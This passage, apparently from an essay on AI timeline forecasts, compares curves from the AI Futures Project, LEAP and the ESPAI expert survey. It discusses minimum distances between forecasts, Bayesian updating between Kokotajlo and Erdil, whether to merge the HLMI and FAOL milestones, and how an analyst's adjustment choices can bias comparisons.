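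The three August curves were out of date within three months. Lifland's gave the coder a 19% chance of arriving by the start of 2028. In November he thought the automated researcher, presumably a harder milestone, was more likely than not to arrive by then. His change of mind was about as large as the August difference between him and Kokotajlo.

#### When the curves are incomplete

Because a cumulative curve never falls, one published point from each of two forecasts can set a minimum distance between them. The AI Futures Project's curve for AI that beats top experts is at 35% or more from 2028 onwards, and LEAP's is at 20% or less until 2039. The gap is therefore at least 15 points for eleven years, which makes the distance at least 0.15² × 11, or about 0.25 years. If the project's figure for 2028 is 50%, the middle of its range, the minimum is 0.3² × 11, or about one year. These minimums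 assume that both forecasts are about the same event, and they ignore the project's condition that no slowdown occurs. Allowing for a slowdown would have to cut the project's 35% by 43% of its value to bring it down to LEAP's 20%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both given probabilities for only one event, an intelligence explosion before the end of 2028, so an analyst can compare their forecasts only at that date. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1. If none came, the result would favour Erdil by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1, and a reader who had thought the two equally credible would raise Erdil's weight from 50% to 62%.

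Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed pool of computing power keep finding better ways to use it, until ten years of progress might take six months. Nobody has yet observed this process in full, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is close and will more likely than not speed up progress a great deal. Erdil also expects striking advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Seeing those advances would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and it would be much more useful to have evidence on how fast AI research speeds up as AI does more of it.

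### One headline curve or several

The dispute over whether to merge ESPAI's milestones is partly about how readers behave. Adamczewski argues that one headline number will spread whatever the organisers do, and that two separate results let people pick the one that suits them. He looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but they clearly lean towards the earlier date.

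He also anticipates that purists might object that experts whose answers depend so heavily on wording have no stable opinion to summarise. He replies that science always combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He adds that the survey's organisers already average answers given as dates with answers given as probabilities, so anyone who opposes merging on principle should separate those too.

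This reply misses a difference between the two cases. Asking for the date at which an event reaches a set probability and asking for its probability by a set date both give points on the same curve, so if the two groups' answers differ systematically, at least one group must be in error. Averaging is reasonable when it is unclear which. The questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event only on one reading of the definitions, and if that reading is wrong, the merged curve doesn't forecast any particular event.

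Merging also requires choosing weights. Adamczewski gave HLMI and FAOL equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. If we interpolate between the published 20%, 50% and 80% dates, the equally weighted mean of the two curves reaches 50% in about 2079. Weighting every respondent equally instead gives about 2067, twelve years earlier. Neither weighting is better justified than the other.

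It is better to merge the two question formats but keep the two milestones separate, and to report both milestones in every summary. Even the shortest summary has room for "an even chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation." Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on a curve instead of its median is sound whether or not the estimates are merged. His own summary, that automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103, gives a planner much more information than the median of 2073.

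### Whether adjustment lets an analyst choose the answer

An analyst who adjusts estimates has a lot of freedom. With only two defensible options at each of the six steps, she could produce 64 different comparisons. She could quote ESPAI's 10% date for HLMI, 2027, to show that AI researchers agree with the AI Futures Project, or its median for FAOL, 2116, to show that the project is far outside professional opinion. Both figures are accurate, and there is some justification for using either.

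This objection is serious even if the analyst acts in good faith. She can limit her freedom by fixing the steps before she looks at the results and applying them to every estimate, including the ones she finds convincing. She should adjust for a difference only where a published number supports the adjustment, and otherwise leave the difference in place and say so. She should also publish the figures after every step. Readers can then see that LEAP and ESPAI were three years apart before adjustment and 10 to 17 years apart after it, and can undo any step they reject.

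Adjustment can bias the result even when each step is correct, if the analyst looks harder for explanations of large gaps than of small ones. Analysts are unlikely to ask why estimates of 2047 and 2050 are so close, even though that agreement came from differences in format and conditions that happened to cancel out. They can avoid this bias by adjusting pairs that agree as carefully as pairs that don't. Leaving estimates unadjusted isn't neutral either, because it treats a mode as a median and the automation of research as equivalent to the automation of plumbing.
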